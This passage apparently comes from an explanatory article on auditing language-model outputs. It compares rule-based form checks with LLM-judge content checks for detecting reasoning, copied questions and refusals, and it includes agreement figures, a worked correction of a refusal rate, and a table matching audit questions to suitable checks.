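A judge model sometimes refuses to classify a response. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful responses, and the researchers counted all 11 as full compliance. GPT-5.5 refused to label 0.5% of the responses that Li and colleagues sent it. Such refusals are rare but likely to occur on the worst material, so an auditor should report them separately instead of dropping them. Many judges also favor heavily formatted answers, so a content check can bring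 back the influence of style that the auditor was trying to avoid.

### Using both

The two methods work well together when a form check handles the cases that need no interpretation and a content check handles the rest. Lei and colleagues did this for 572,688 responses from six models. One rule checked whether a response contained anything besides the answer in the required format. Responses with no text before the answer contained no visible reasoning, so nobody had to read them. For the other responses, GPT-5.5 received only the question and the text before the answer. This input left out which model had written the text, the instruction that model had received and whether the answer was right. GPT-5.5 assigned one of five labels, including paraphrase and explicit reasoning, and quoted the words that supported the label.

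The researchers also checked for text that merely copied the question. They flagged a passage if it and the question had similar lengths and each contained at least 80% of the other's four-word runs. They flagged 310 of the 572,688 responses, or 0.05%.

This rule finds only close copies. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word question breaks four of its 17 four-word runs. The remaining 13 are 76% of the total, too few for the rule to flag the passage. The judge could recognise looser restatements. In a subset of 477,240 responses, it labelled 477 as paraphrases with no reasoning, while the copying rule flagged 176. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the judge gave a different label to responses that restated the question and then reasoned about it. By either count, restatement was too rare to affect the main results.

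People checked the methods on 600 responses. The answer-only rule agreed with them on whether any text came before the answer in 565 cases (94.2%). The other 35 cases differed because the rule also required the answer to be in a readable format, so these were differences in definition, not counting errors. GPT-5.5 agreed with five annotators an average of 98.8% of the time on whether a response contained explicit reasoning.

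That figure includes 198 responses with no text before the answer, on which the judge and the annotators agreed by definition. On the 402 that people had to read, agreement was about 98.2%. This is still far better than the judges did on slop, probably because the question was much clearer. The annotators agreed closely with one another about what counted as reasoning, while the editors could not agree about what counted as slop.

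An auditor can use a similar approach for refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined phrase matching with human evaluation. In the invented example, the auditor would check all 135 flagged responses and find the 90 real refusals, then check a random sample of the 865 unflagged responses for missed ones. A sample of 200 would contain about two of the 10 missed refusals on average, with a 93% chance of containing at least one. The auditor would read 335 responses instead of 1,000, but the estimate of how many missed refusals remain would be rough because the sample would contain so few.

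The auditor can also correct the total with the formula that Holzwarth and colleagues used for marker words, taking the list's error rates from a hand-labelled sample. In the example, the list catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 other responses, or 5%. The corrected rate is $(0.135 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or 10%, which matches the true rate. After the update that changed the model's wording, the true rate was still 10%, but the same calculation would turn the reported 7.5% into 2.9%. The auditor therefore needs to label a new sample after every update, and a separate one for each model.

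The choice of check depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Does the response meet a length or layout limit? | Form |
| Does the model overuse a phrase? | Form for the rate, content for whether each use is warranted |
| Has the service's style changed? | Form |
| Did the model refuse? | Form to find likely refusals, then content for the flagged responses and a sample of the rest |
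| Did it endorse a false belief? | Content, with the correct answer to hand |
| Is medical advice safe? | Content, by someone with medical knowledge |
| Is an article worth reading? | Content, with several readers and separate questions about each problem |
| Did a student model pick up a hidden trait? | Tests of the student's behaviour |
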